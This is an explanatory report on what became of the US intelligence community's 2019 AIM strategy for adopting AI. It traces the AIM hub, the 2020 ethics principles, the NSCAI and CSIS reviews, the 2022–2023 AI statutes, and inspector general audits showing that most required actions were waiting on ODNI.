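# What became of the US intelligence community's 2019 AI strategy (the AIM Initiative)

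## What the 2019 strategy promised and its first steps

The AIM Initiative is a plan for US intelligence agencies to adopt artificial intelligence together instead of one by one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, published it on 16 January 2019. AIM stands for "augmenting intelligence using machines", and the plan covers data storage, computing, purchasing, recruitment, testing and long-term research. Its results are harder to establish than its promises because so much intelligence work is secret. The public text, some press reports and a few officials' biographies allow a fair account of the first two years, but they don't show what the agencies built on classified networks.

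### The community and its coordinator

The US intelligence community consists of 18 government organisations, which officials call elements. C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* counted 17 when the strategy appeared. The CIA is an independent agency. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets imagery and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) runs spy satellites. All three belong to the Defense Department. Other elements are small offices inside departments such as Treasury. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress created the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to prevent further lapses in sharing and coordination, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as new intelligence czar* (2026) recounts.

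The DNI mostly coordinates the intelligence community rather than commanding it. The 2004 law that created the post made the DNI head of the community but barred the DNI from running any single element, and it left the Defense Department in charge of the NSA, the NGA and the NRO. Most elements therefore answer to a cabinet secretary as well as to the DNI, and critics have argued ever since that the compromises behind the law made the post too weak. The DNI's main source of influence is oversight of the community's central budget. Sue Gordon, then the Principal Deputy DNI, told a conference in 2018 that things would change "because I control the budget of the Intelligence Community", according to Trajectory Magazine's *Building to Scale and “Creating Anew”*. ODNI's own staff is small, with about 2,000 people at the start of 2025 and fewer than 1,300 by July 2026.

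A plan for the whole community thus needed the elements' consent as well as ODNI's signature. ODNI's *The AIM Initiative* said that the implementation plan should be the community's own rather than one ODNI had made for it, and credited a team with members from six elements besides ODNI, including the CIA, the NSA and the FBI.

### Too much data, too few analysts

The problem was that sensors, satellites and the internet were producing data at an accelerating rate, and the number of people able to read it was not keeping up. The strategy's best-known figure came from Robert Cardillo, then director of the NGA, who estimated in 2017 that at the current, accelerating pace of collection, his agency would need over 8 million imagery analysts by 2037 to process all its imagery. He extended a trend over twenty years to show that hiring could not solve the problem, and the figure is more useful as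 an argument for automation than as a forecast.

The drafters saw added urgency in the actions of Russia and China, which they said were investing aggressively in AI for military and intelligence purposes, and they worried about forged audio and video. Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Turn to AI to Stay Ahead of Adversaries* (2019) reported that hundreds of AI initiatives were already under way. The community lacked a way to join them up. ODNI gave three reasons for a common strategy: the community's elements were bidding against one another for the same scarce specialists, machine learning needs large sets of labelled data that no one should have to assemble twice, and all of this work depends on shared computing.

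### The four investment objectives

The first objective, marked "immediate and ongoing", was to build a foundation of data and computing. It called for data that many analytic systems could access, common standards for labelling, current hardware and better intelligence on other countries' AI. In Federal News Network's *Intelligence community laying foundation for AI data analysis*, Dean Souleles, ODNI's chief technology adviser and the strategy's primary author, explained why preparing the data was difficult. Image recognition had advanced because university researchers published ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that people had sorted into categories. Intelligence data is mostly raw, such as hours of drone video in which perhaps two minutes matter, and someone has to mark those minutes before a machine can learn from them. Souleles pointed out in Defense One's *Spies Like AI*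 (2020) that an agency with secret footage cannot pay crowds of strangers online to label it, as companies can with their data.

Next, in the "short term", the strategy called for quickly adopting commercial and open-source tools. Private investment was much larger than the government's, so ODNI wanted the elements to buy or borrow the best narrow systems (those that do one task, such as translation or face recognition) and save their own money for needs the market didn't meet. This phase included the AIM Center, a workshop for rapid prototypes.

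The "medium term" objective covered AI assurance and multimodal AI. AI assurance is roughly the work of establishing that a system performs as intended, withstands attack and can explain its answers. The strategy openly acknowledged that this was a long way off. A classifier trained on photographs taken from the ground may fail on overhead images, and very small changes to an image can fool it. Models also become less accurate as the world comes to differ from their training data, which engineers call concept drift. Multimodal AI relates several kinds of data, for instance intercepted audio with satellite imagery and video. This is as much an organisational problem as a technical one, because different parts of the intelligence community collect different kinds of data.

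The strategy's timetable was in some tension with its guiding principles. It scheduled commercial tools first and investment in assurance later, but the principles required work on assurance "in parallel with AI systems". An element in a hurry could keep to the timetable without doing that work in parallel.

Basic research on "sense-making", which the glossary defines as "creating understanding in situations of high complexity", came last. The strategy argued that sense-making would take more than fusing several streams of data to answer one narrow question. Analysts and machines would need shared models of a situation before people could trust the machines' interpretation of it, which would require research on how to represent knowledge, goals and intent.

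### Promises that can be checked

Much of the text is exhortation, but five commitments are definite enough to test against later evidence:

- The community would establish an AIM Center, with AI specialists from across the elements and experts from industry.
- ODNI would write an industry partnership plan with the elements, covering companies' access to government data, exchanges of skills and shared contracts.
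- Machine-learning models would count as assets of the whole community, not of the agency that trained them, and elements would share training data "to the maximum extent allowable".
- Projects would define their measures of success up front and test against them on a schedule.
- The Principal Deputy Director, together with the community's Deputy Executive Committee, would sponsor the strategy.

An outsider can easily verify the first and last of these. The promise on sharing is harder to check because each element has its own view of what is allowed. To address this, the strategy warns that secrecy rules "must not be used as an excuse" to limit sharing unnecessarily, but it names nobody to decide when that is happening.

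### How complete was it as a strategy?

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, graded the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and nine related plans on ten characteristics of a comprehensive strategy. GAO took seven of these from its earlier work on strategic planning and three from federal standards for internal control. It graded only Pentagon documents, so the AIM grades in the table are this report's own, based only on the public text.

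| Characteristic | Pentagon 2018 (GAO) | AIM 2019 | Reason for the AIM grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | Full | A stated aim: lasting information advantage through rapid adoption |
| Problem, scope and method | Partial | Partial | Clear problem and scope, but no account of how the team worked |
| Goals and objectives | Full | Full | Four objectives in order of time |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Partial | Partial | Many activities, no dated milestones, no measures |
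| Resources and investments | Partial | Partial | Kinds of investment, no costs |
| Roles and coordination | Partial | Partial | Named sponsors and lists of partners' roles, no duties for individual elements |
| External factors | Partial | Full | Rivals' AI, competition for talent, limits of the technology |
| Ethical values | Full | Partial | Consultation with privacy and civil liberties staff, no statement of values |
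| Workforce | Full | Full | Detailed plans for recruitment, training and rotation |
| Risk | Partial | Partial | Technical failures and some remedies, little on risks to the plan itself |

Both totals are four full and six partial, though the mix differs. The AIM grade for activities and measures is generous, because GAO found milestones and measures for at least some of the Pentagon's activities and the AIM text has none. The weaknesses were common in that period. None of the nine related Pentagon plans fully described its resources or its risks.

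The AIM text contains no budget for the initiative, no deadline and no numerical target. Its figures describe conditions outside the initiative: the 8 million analysts, the growth of web traffic, and the $26 billion to $39 billion that private investors put into AI in 2016. The text attaches no years to "short term" and "medium term", so it gives no basis for judging whether results arrived on time.

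Dates may still have existed elsewhere. The list of acronyms includes an "Intelligence Community AAA Implementation Plan" (AAA stands for artificial intelligence, automation and augmentation), a separate document that could well contain funding, milestones and named officials. Pentagon practice makes this plausible, since an Army official told GAO that performance measures normally go into the order that carries out a strategy, not the strategy itself. But ODNI gave the public, and any member of Congress who read only the public version, nothing to measure progress by.

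### The center that became a hub

In August 2018, before the strategy came out, Gordon said that the community was establishing the center in concert with the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to C4ISRNET's *Here are the intelligence community's top 6 priorities* (2018). By 2019 it was called the "AIM Innovation Hub." Nancy Morgan, the community's chief data officer, told a technology forum that work on the Washington hub was under way, and MeriTalk reported that she wanted "industry and nontraditional partners" to take part.

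The hub did open. An ODNI news release of July 2020 credits Souleles with founding it. An undated speaker's biography, BigMarker's *Outgoing Chief Technology Advisor*, lists him as director of the hub, "the IC's innovation center for artificial intelligence and machine learning". A later workshop programme from the National Academies, which lists him as a private consultant, names him as founding director of the community's "AI Innovation Center". The names almost certainly refer to one body, the promised AIM Center. But a press release and two biographies are thin evidence. They include no staff numbers, budget or finished prototype, so whether the hub did what the strategy set out for it remains unknown.

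The AIM name remained in use after the hub's founder left. MeriTalk's *Intel Agencies Adopting AI First Approach* reported that Rachel Grunspan was AIM director at ODNI in July 2023 and was talking about an "AI-first" community. In an April 2024 speech, John Beieler, ODNI's head of science and technology and by then also its chief AI officer, said that ODNI was hiring a group chief for AI and that a council of chief AI officers now linked the community's elements (ClearanceJobs, *ODNI Advances AI Efforts Pushing for an Agile IC*, 2024). An undated biography of Michaela Mesquite, in Potomac Officers Club's *Deputy IC Chief AI Officer*, lists coordinating investment, bringing experts together and developing policy as duties of the AIM group, which she led in an acting capacity. This is useful administrative work, but it does not include prototyping. The public record does not show when the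 hub closed or whether ODNI folded it into the group. Inspectors general later found that some agencies were still relying on the AIM strategy itself in 2024.

There is less evidence of what came of the industry partnership plan. Companies received invitations, as Morgan's remarks show, and in 2024 ODNI signed an agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Beieler said at the same conference that the community was still updating its procurement policies to work quickly with companies, a need the strategy had identified five years before.

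### The network and the early uses

ODNI set up, or at least planned, an AIM network around the hub. An undated handout on the website of AFCEA, an association for people in defence communications and intelligence, lists five functions for it. The network would solve problems that cut across agencies and types of intelligence, "encourage and harmonize" other AI efforts, build up the digital foundation, remove policy and legal obstacles, and deepen understanding of adversaries' AI. The handout also assigns autonomous vehicles, simulation, maintenance and supply to the military, and anomaly detection, identity intelligence, sense-making and the study of deception to the intelligence community. The two would share work on data standards, cloud computing and the validation of AI systems. "Encourage and harmonize" describes a coordinating role, and the handout mentions no power to make an element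 hand over a model or drop a duplicate project.

A year after the strategy was published, Souleles publicly described some uses of AI. The Open Source Enterprise, the unit that follows public media, was using software to search the world's news. At the NGA, language tools were speeding up warnings to ships about pirates and changes to charts. NSA staff had trained a system on past audits to predict which searches of intercepted communications would legally have to be reported, so that compliance officers could get to them sooner. These applications are modest, and little ties them to the strategy. In August 2018, before the strategy was published, Gordon had already described automated image processing at the NGA and automated analysis of data streams at the NRO.

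### Ethics principles, July 2020

On 23 July 2020 the community released two documents on AI ethics, a set of principles and a framework. According to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), the principles commit the elements to AI that is lawful, transparent, accountable, objective, equitable and secure by design, and that protects privacy and civil liberties, leaves room for human judgment and follows good scientific practice. Data scientists and privacy officers wrote the framework, which sets out what the elements should consider when deciding whether and how to use AI against a threat.

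This filled the largest gap in the 2019 text compared with the Pentagon's. It is also one of the few early products the public can read in full. It is less certain how binding the documents are. John Ratcliffe, then the DNI, said they would "help guide" mission leaders and data scientists, and the release announced no reporting duty and no penalty for an element that ignored them.

### A sponsor's post without a confirmed holder

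The strategy justified having an executive sponsor by citing private firms, where strong executive leadership "goes hand in hand with stronger AI adoption". That sponsor, Gordon, left on 15 August 2019, seven months after publication, as did Dan Coats, the DNI who had signed the strategy's foreword with her. Breaking Defense's *IC Must Embrace Public Data To Use AI Effectively* (2019) noted that President Trump had passed her over for acting director.

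The Senate-confirmed post then stood empty for almost two years, until Stacey Dixon took the oath on 4 August 2021, as ODNI's *Dr. Stacey Dixon* records. The work did not stop, because from October 2019 a series of officials with the title of principal executive filled much of the role, and the committee of deputies remained as co-sponsor. But three people held that title in under eighteen months, while the directorship passed through two acting heads to Ratcliffe and then to Avril Haines. It was a poor time to lack a settled advocate, since the plan relied on persuading other departments' agencies to share their data and models. The post was still vacant in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of experts that Congress had set up, assessed the community's progress.

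## The 2021 commission's findings and the laws that followed

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. In March 2021 the commission recommended that the intelligence community become "AI-ready" by 2025 and that ODNI have a technology chief with the power to enforce common standards. Congress took up part of this advice in December 2022, when it gave the DNI and every element of the intelligence community legal duties on AI, with deadlines and audits that the AIM strategy had lacked.

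### How the commission worked

According to *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the 15 commissioners came from technology, national security, business and academia. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had been chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, the vice chair, had been deputy defense secretary. Jason Matheny had directed IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and Gilman Louie had founded In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests on behalf of the intelligence agencies. Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, head of Amazon's cloud division, ran businesses that sold to government.

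NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* acknowledges that departments lent the commission civilian and military staff and spent many hours explaining their missions. Over two years, the commissioners and their staff held hundreds of discussions (NSCAI's *Preface* describes the process). Few outside scholars get this kind of access, but it also meant that the commission relied largely on the agencies for information about their own work.

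The commissioners wanted to match the pace of the technology, so they began issuing recommendations every quarter with NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contained 66 more, with draft bill text attached. The final report went to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). It was 756 pages long, and nearly all of its 16 chapters had a companion "blueprint for action" with more detailed steps.

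### Why adoption was slow

The commission thought that intelligence would benefit from AI more than any other national security mission. In the January 2021 draft of its intelligence chapter, it gave the intelligence community some credit. The agencies had bought a shared commercial cloud service as early as 2013, and some of them had "made great strides" and were ahead of the rest of government. The commission also credited AIM with having "provided direction and a framework for broader adoption", though it got the name slightly wrong ("Augmenting Intelligence with Machines").

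But the commissioners also listed barriers in legal authorities, policies, budgets, data sharing and technical standards, and warned that none of their recommendations would work without substantial reform of security clearances. Agencies did not routinely accept one another's security approval of software, so a tool that one agency had cleared could face a new review at another. The approval process could delay commercial AI tools until they were no longer cutting-edge. People often had to move raw data or finished analysis by hand between specialists in different fields, such as signals and imagery.

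NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) called the shortage of technical staff the greatest obstacle to making the Pentagon and the intelligence community AI-ready by 2025. According to the report, technical experts stayed away mainly because they believed, often correctly, that government would not give them meaningful work or modern tools, rather than because of pay.

Most of this would already have been familiar in 2019, when the AIM strategy came out. Two years later, a well-informed commission still found the main obstacles in place. That doesn't prove the strategy had failed, because two years, one of them a pandemic year, is a short time to fix such problems.

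### What "AI-ready" meant

The commission defined an AI-ready community as one whose staff would have basic digital skills and access to the infrastructure and software needed to use AI at every stage of the intelligence cycle, from deciding what to collect to delivering the finished analysis. The draft chapter attached some demanding practices to this definition. AI systems would process all available data before an analyst looked at it, and every intelligence product would come in two versions, one for people to read and one for other agencies' systems to take in automatically.

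The next target was "AI-enabled intelligence" by 2030. By then, learning systems would continuously process material from every kind of source, and machines would do a growing share of the analysis as analysts came to trust them. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* summarised the final version as a call to fully automate many intelligence tasks by 2030.

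The commission featured the 2025 date prominently in its public message. "By 2025, the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community must be AI-ready," Schmidt and Work said in a statement quoted in GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) led with the same goal. But nobody said what share of intelligence staff needed the skills or how many systems had to exchange data, so outsiders could not check whether the community met the target. In its draft, the commission told the Pentagon to set performance goals for AI readiness by the end of 2021. It asked the intelligence agencies only for "data-driven ways of communicating operational gains", to persuade Congress to allow more flexible spending.

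People close to the commission were still asking for sweeping change in 2025. Schmidt had gone on to lead a successor body, the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose January 2025 report *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* urged the community to "revolutionize its approach to its work". In an earlier chapter on intelligence, the project had judged that leaders' efforts had not yet produced lasting, community-wide change. These are informed opinions from a group whose purpose is to press for reform, and they include no count of what the agencies were using.

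### A technology chief who could enforce standards

The commission's main request of ODNI was that the DNI make ODNI's existing director of science and technology the intelligence community's chief technology officer, with authority to set common technical standards and enforce them on all the elements. The director's job was mostly coordination. In a 2022 study, the National Academies described it as helping agencies work together and developing a community-wide science strategy. The commission made the proposal in October 2020 and kept it in the January draft, adding that the new officer should oversee the AIM strategy.

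The October version specified two supporting tools. One was a fund for promising AI applications that were nearing the end of their research stage but had no agency budget for the next one, a point at which many projects end. The other was a technology annex to the National Intelligence Strategy, a roadmap for matching emerging technologies to the community's most pressing needs.

The draft asked ODNI for several other changes:

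- A senior council would weigh the risk of adopting a new technology against the cost of going without it.
- ODNI would coordinate more closely with the Pentagon, so that the two did not build the same AI tools twice.
- A new executive would direct the collection of intelligence on other countries' emerging technology.
- ODNI would use AI to shorten the investigations behind security clearances.

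Moving oversight of AIM to a technical official would have made the strategy less dependent on the vacant post of Principal Deputy DNI. It would also have placed oversight one rank lower, which may explain why the commissioners insisted on enforcement powers. An official below the deputy level would struggle to persuade the NSA or the CIA to adopt a standard they disliked.

### A second opinion from CSIS

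In January 2021, after a year of work, a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published its own study. *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* found the community "flatly behind the technology curve". The task force's members said ODNI had given them critical guidance, and they credited the AIM Initiative with laying the groundwork for their study. Avril Haines co-chaired the task force until July 2020 and became DNI in the month it published. Robert Cardillo, who made the estimate of 8 million imagery analysts, was also a member.

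The two groups agreed that useful technology already existed, that China and Russia were moving fast, and that small adjustments would not be enough. Both wanted more use of AI on open sources, more intelligence on foreign technology, and central funding for new capabilities.

CSIS and the commission differed most on the cause. CSIS wrote that the main obstacle "is not technology, it is culture", meaning risk-averse institutions and a workforce attached to traditional methods. The commission put more weight on rules, budgets, standards and skills. The remedy depends on the cause, since Congress can rewrite procurement rules but cannot order analysts to trust machines. But the causes are hard to separate in practice. An official who refuses to accept another agency's security approval may be cautious by temperament, or may know they will be blamed if something goes wrong.

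They also disagreed about leadership. CSIS wanted the Principal Deputy DNI to be the senior official for innovation, as under AIM, with advice from a board of outside technologists. It also set at least one measurable target, calling for agencies to double the number of posts for targeting and collecting scientific and technical intelligence by 2023.

The agreement between the two reports is weaker support than it looks, because the groups behind them overlapped. Matheny sat on both bodies, CSIS thanked the commission for its work, and the commission's draft cites the CSIS report several times. Both were groups of former officials and technologists who had talked to many of the same people.

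### Commissioners with something to sell

Several commissioners led companies that stood to gain from their advice. Catz's Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to government. Jassy's interest was more direct, because the commission's example of early progress in the intelligence community was the 2013 cloud contract, which went to Amazon. The commission made some allowance for conflicts of interest. Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on chapters 2 and 11, which covered the Pentagon's technical foundations and a national research infrastructure. VentureBeat reported no abstentions on the intelligence chapter.

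The best reply is that much of the advice for intelligence agencies, such as clearance reform and a council on risk, was of little direct use to a vendor. The commission also argued against relying wholly on contractors, who have an incentive to fulfil their contracts and little reason to question a badly conceived requirement. It wanted government to employ its own AI developers, and said that government leaders, but never industry, had made the case to it for outsourcing everything. Elected politicians had reached a similar diagnosis. In 2020 the House intelligence committee's Subcommittee on Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research blamed rules and "a culture that often punishes risk and cements the status quo" in its report *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*.

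This reply is convincing about the list of obstacles but less convincing about the urgency. Commissioners from technology firms were likely to see slow adoption as the main danger, and to spend less time asking which tasks the agencies might do better without AI. CSIS had a similar problem, since its four sponsors included the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union raised a different objection, saying that the commission recognised some dangers of AI but should have insisted on civil rights protections before intelligence agencies deployed the systems widely.

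Expert review of this kind is good evidence about obstacles. People who submit software for approval know how long it takes, and a rule that officials in several agencies complain about is probably a problem. But such review is poor evidence of how much progress agencies made. The commissioners did not say which agencies had made great strides, how many analysts used AI or whether adoption had sped up after 2019. Without published measurements from before and after the strategy, even a well-informed panel could not tell readers how much difference AIM had made.

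### Title LXVII: duties for every element

The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the defense authorization act for the same fiscal year. Its Title LXVII deals with AI and other emerging technology. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2024) summarised the title as requiring the DNI and the agencies to bring AI into intelligence operations.

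The central provision, which Congress.wiki reproduces in its current form, requires the DNI to establish policies, standards and procedures for acquiring, developing, using and maintaining AI. Their stated purpose is "to accelerate and increase" adoption. The policies must be consistent with ODNI's ethics principles and framework of July 2020, or with whatever replaces them, which gives those documents some legal weight. The DNI must also tell the elements how to provide for AI in their budgets, and influence over budgets is the office's strongest means of getting them to follow the policy.

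The head of each intelligence community element must name a senior official to lead its AI work. The job covers buying, technology, staffing and finance, and the officials must meet regularly with the DNI. Congress later gave them the title of chief AI officer.

Other parts of the title concern purchasing. The bill behind it, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), had sections on reducing barriers to AI contracts and on "additional transaction authority", which allows agreements outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. This suits small technology firms that have never dealt with those rules. The bill also provided for Offices of Commercial Integration to help companies work with the agencies, but the final law required only an implementation plan and a study of whether such offices were advisable. A more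 unusual section of the bill called for a policy on user adoption metrics in certain contracts for AI software. An agency that followed such a policy would know whether its staff used the software it had bought. The commission's report lacked figures of this kind.

Finally, Congress required the elements to report to it on their AI work by 21 June 2023, 180 days after the law took effect. The inspector general responsible for each element had two years, until 23 December 2024, to audit its progress. The audits matter more to the public because inspectors general often publish at least a summary, while reports to the intelligence committees are seldom released.

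### Section 7513: minimum standards for models

Title LXVII left the content of the DNI's policies fairly open. A year later Congress became more specific. Section 7513 of the fiscal 2024 act, which became law on 22 December 2023, gave the DNI one year to issue policies that would:

- define common terms for AI and machine learning;
- set minimum guidelines for evaluating models, including when to monitor, retrain or retire them, how to audit them and when to test them against deliberate attack;
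- require agencies to write down performance objectives, and to enforce them by contract when they buy from outside;
- track which other systems an agency affects when it retrains or retires a model;
- set minimum documentation for purchased AI and for artificial or filled-in training data;
- explain how agencies should acquire and use models that a third party has already trained.

The DNI must review or revise the policies every year. Much of this list turns the AIM strategy's goals for AI assurance into practical requirements. For example, the duty to monitor models addresses concept drift. The last item was timely because by late 2023 agencies increasingly wanted to adapt large commercial models rather than build their own.

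The DNI had until 22 December 2024 to issue the minimum guidelines, and the inspectors general had to finish their audits by the following day. Auditors could easily end up judging an agency's AI work before the common standards for it existed.

The fiscal 2025 act, from December 2024, did not change this central provision. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Additional responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for artificial intelligence policies* lists the 2022 and 2023 acts but not this one.

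### Which advice became law

| NSCAI's advice | What the 2022 and 2023 acts required | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Common technical standards across the community | DNI policies and standards, then minimum guidelines for models | Close |
| Senior leads for responsible AI across government | A lead official in each element, mainly to promote and coordinate adoption | Close, with a different emphasis |
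| Faster and more flexible purchasing | New contracting powers and fewer barriers to AI contracts | Close |
| A technology chief for the community, able to enforce standards | Responsibility for standards given to the DNI | Partial |
| A fund for promising AI without an agency budget | DNI guidance on how elements budget for AI | Weak |
| AI-ready by 2025 | Deadlines for reports, audits and policies, none for readiness | None |

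The laws follow the commission most closely on rules and officials, which Congress can create by statute at little cost, and less closely on money and on power over other departments' agencies. Congress eventually addressed chief technology officers too, but at the agency level. A separate provision requires the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and three other elements each to appoint one, who may not also serve as chief information officer or chief data officer, according to PolicyRisk's *Designation of a chief technology officer*. The provision gives individual agencies more technical leadership but doesn't give ODNI any more control over them. The Cipher Brief's *How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI* notes that the CIA had appointed its first chief technology officer under William Burns, its director from 2021 to 2025.

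The commission probably influenced these laws, since it worked closely with members of Congress and their staff and supplied draft bill text. But the House subcommittee had made its own legislative proposals in 2020, and staff of both intelligence committees had helped the CSIS task force, so the drafters got similar ideas from several sources.

AIM had little visible effect on the statutes. The central provision names ODNI's ethics principles and framework but not the 2019 strategy, and no section heading in the House bill mentions AIM. A committee report or a classified annex may refer to it in passing. The 2022 and 2023 acts did not require any element of the intelligence community to carry out the strategy, so an agency could meet its new legal duties on AI without consulting it.

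## What inspectors general found and how Congress responded

In spring 2019, a few months after the AIM strategy appeared, the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, warned that investment in AI was outpacing investment in its oversight. This was the main theme of his introduction to his office's *Semiannual Report* (2019). He wrote that none of AIM's four investment objectives explicitly included the need for oversight, though some might imply it. If the imbalance continued, inspectors could lack the people and tools to judge whether AI methods were sound and lawful, which could create an "accountability deficit".

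Atkinson cited public reports of hundreds of millions of dollars in planned AI investment across national security. He gave no figures for spending on oversight, but saw little sign that it was a priority. He added that the agencies would have to back official assurances of lawful use with evidence the public could understand. Nathan Strout of C4ISRNET gave the release date as 30 May. By November, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019), Atkinson's office had begun listing the community's existing and planned AI projects.

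Oversight was still short of resources six years later. In the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), covering October 2024 to March 2025, the acting inspector general reported postponing all discretionary work to clear a backlog of reviews that Congress had ordered. An audit of AI was therefore much more likely if Congress required it, as it had in Title LXVII.

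### The audits of the elements

The inspectors general coordinated their Title LXVII audits through a working group that met monthly and developed a standard framework. The group disbanded in October 2024 after completing audits at every element, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Detailed results are public for four elements: the FBI and the intelligence offices of the Energy Department, the Treasury Department, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

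| Element | Period | Provisions counted | Met by the element | Dependent on ODNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | February to October 2024 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| FBI | December 2022 to September 2024 | 15 | 3 | 10 |
| DEA | December 2022 to September 2024 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Treasury | June 2023 to April 2024 | 23 | 3 | 16, plus 3 of Treasury's own duties |

The Department of Energy's intelligence office was directly responsible for only two of the 13 requirements. It had met one by naming a chief AI officer, but it had not sent Congress the AI report due in June 2023. The DNI had the lead on the other 11, and ODNI had not asked the office for input on most of them, according to the department's Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024).

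The headline count of one completed requirement out of 13 is slightly too low. An appendix marks a second as complete because in February 2024 the DNI gave the heads of all elements authority to make flexible research and prototype agreements worth up to $75 million each. That left ten requirements awaiting action by ODNI. One of those, on certifying purchased software, didn't apply to the office because, its officials said, they had developed all their systems in-house.

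The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has the clearest account of ODNI's part. Thirteen of the 15 provisions called for action by ODNI, which had completed one, the same contracting delegation. The FBI and the DEA met two others without waiting for ODNI, but neither could finish the remaining ten. For one of those ten, a recruitment plan, ODNI had asked the elements about their skill gaps. Officials in the intelligence community inspector general's office confirmed in August 2024 that ODNI had not acted on the other nine.

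Treasury's intelligence office had no AI. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) found the office responsible for seven of the 23 provisions. The office had met three, but its report reached Congress 33 days late and it named an official for security approvals 402 days late. It had not met three others because it was waiting for DNI guidelines, and it had overlooked the last, which required delegating the new contracting authority to a suitable official.

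The other 16 provisions required the DNI to coordinate or consult with the elements, and Treasury staff said the DNI had done so for two. The auditors had emails and meeting records for those two, but for the other 14 they relied on what staff told them. Several of these provisions let the DNI choose which elements to consult, so leaving out a small office was not necessarily a breach.

The inspector general's office at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies military intelligence, set out to determine how far the agency's AI efforts had improved collection and analysis. Its public summary, *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2024), states that the auditors made ten recommendations in a report dated 20 December 2024. The auditors' findings are not public.

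### Why the counts cannot be pooled

ODNI accounted for 85% of the provisions at Energy, 67% at the FBI and the DEA, and 70% at Treasury. Including the three Treasury duties that were waiting for guidelines raises the Treasury figure to 83%. The shares all point to ODNI as the bottleneck, but their average would mean little.

The auditors drew up different lists of duties from the same law. Energy's and Justice's auditors left out provisions that gave their departments' intelligence elements no role, while Treasury's split some sections into several duties. Adding the lists together would count one missing ODNI policy three times. The audits also cover different periods, with Treasury's running to April 2024 and Justice's to September.

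The auditors also differed in when they marked a provision as met. One provision calls for each element to send the DNI a list of up to ten promising technology projects a year, but ODNI had not issued the guidelines for these lists. The DEA's office sent no list because it had no projects of its own, and its auditors marked the provision as met. Treasury and Energy also sent no list, but their auditors marked it as unmet.

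Elements that met more provisions were not necessarily further along with AI. The DEA's office met more provisions than the FBI but had only one AI tool and no plans to acquire more, while the FBI had an AI Ethics Council and was taking inventory of its systems. Treasury had no AI but delivered its report to Congress. Energy, the FBI and the DEA had at least some AI work to report but had still not delivered their reports more than a year after the deadline.

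### The strategy as a stopgap

Officials told the Department of Energy's auditors that until the DNI issued standards for acquiring and using AI, they were relying on the AIM strategy and ODNI's data strategy for 2023 to 2025. AIM was still in use more than five years after publication, partly because the standards that should have followed it had not been issued.

AIM was a poor substitute for internal policies because it sets investment priorities and does not cover what tests a model must pass, who may approve it, or when to retire it. Energy's officials also drew on outside ethics frameworks, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and their department's guide to generative AI, but they had not begun an internal policy. The office's chief information officer, who had no experience implementing AI, planned to use ordinary controls such as configuration management,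 which tracks changes to a system. Those controls would not by themselves reveal concept drift.

Energy is the only clear public case of this reliance on AIM. Other elements may also have relied on it, but the Justice and Treasury audits contain no evidence of this.

Agencies also did some of the sharing that AIM had called for. Energy used AI from other agencies, and the DEA got its one AI tool, which sorts and summarises open foreign reporting on drugs, from another element that had built and vetted it. Neither audit credits AIM for this. Borrowing a vetted tool probably makes more sense for small offices than building one.

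The Justice auditors still thought the DEA's office should look more closely at AI. Each month its staff reviewed thousands of investigative reports and produced about 800 intelligence products by hand. They had sought tools to automate the work, but the DEA funded agency-wide systems instead. The office had no backlog, so the argument for AI was that it would free analysts for other work.

### Money, people, old systems and unsettled rules

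Officials at all four elements named a lack of money as an obstacle, and those at Treasury considered it the main one. Treasury's intelligence office asked for funds to explore AI in fiscal 2025, but the department left them out of its budget request. Energy's office completed its fiscal 2025 budget without enough money to implement AI fully, so the shortfall could not be fixed until fiscal 2026 at the earliest. FBI staff said that without a research and development budget, they found it hard to justify spending on unproven technology when operations needed the same money.

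Skilled staff were also scarce. The Justice Department's chief AI officer said that the department paid far less than similar private jobs, and that routine government computing work offered nothing unique to attract the best candidates. FBI staff said that many people with the right skills could not pass background investigations, and that those who joined had limited prospects of promotion unless they were agents. Treasury needed people who could evaluate AI code and manage the new kinds of contract.

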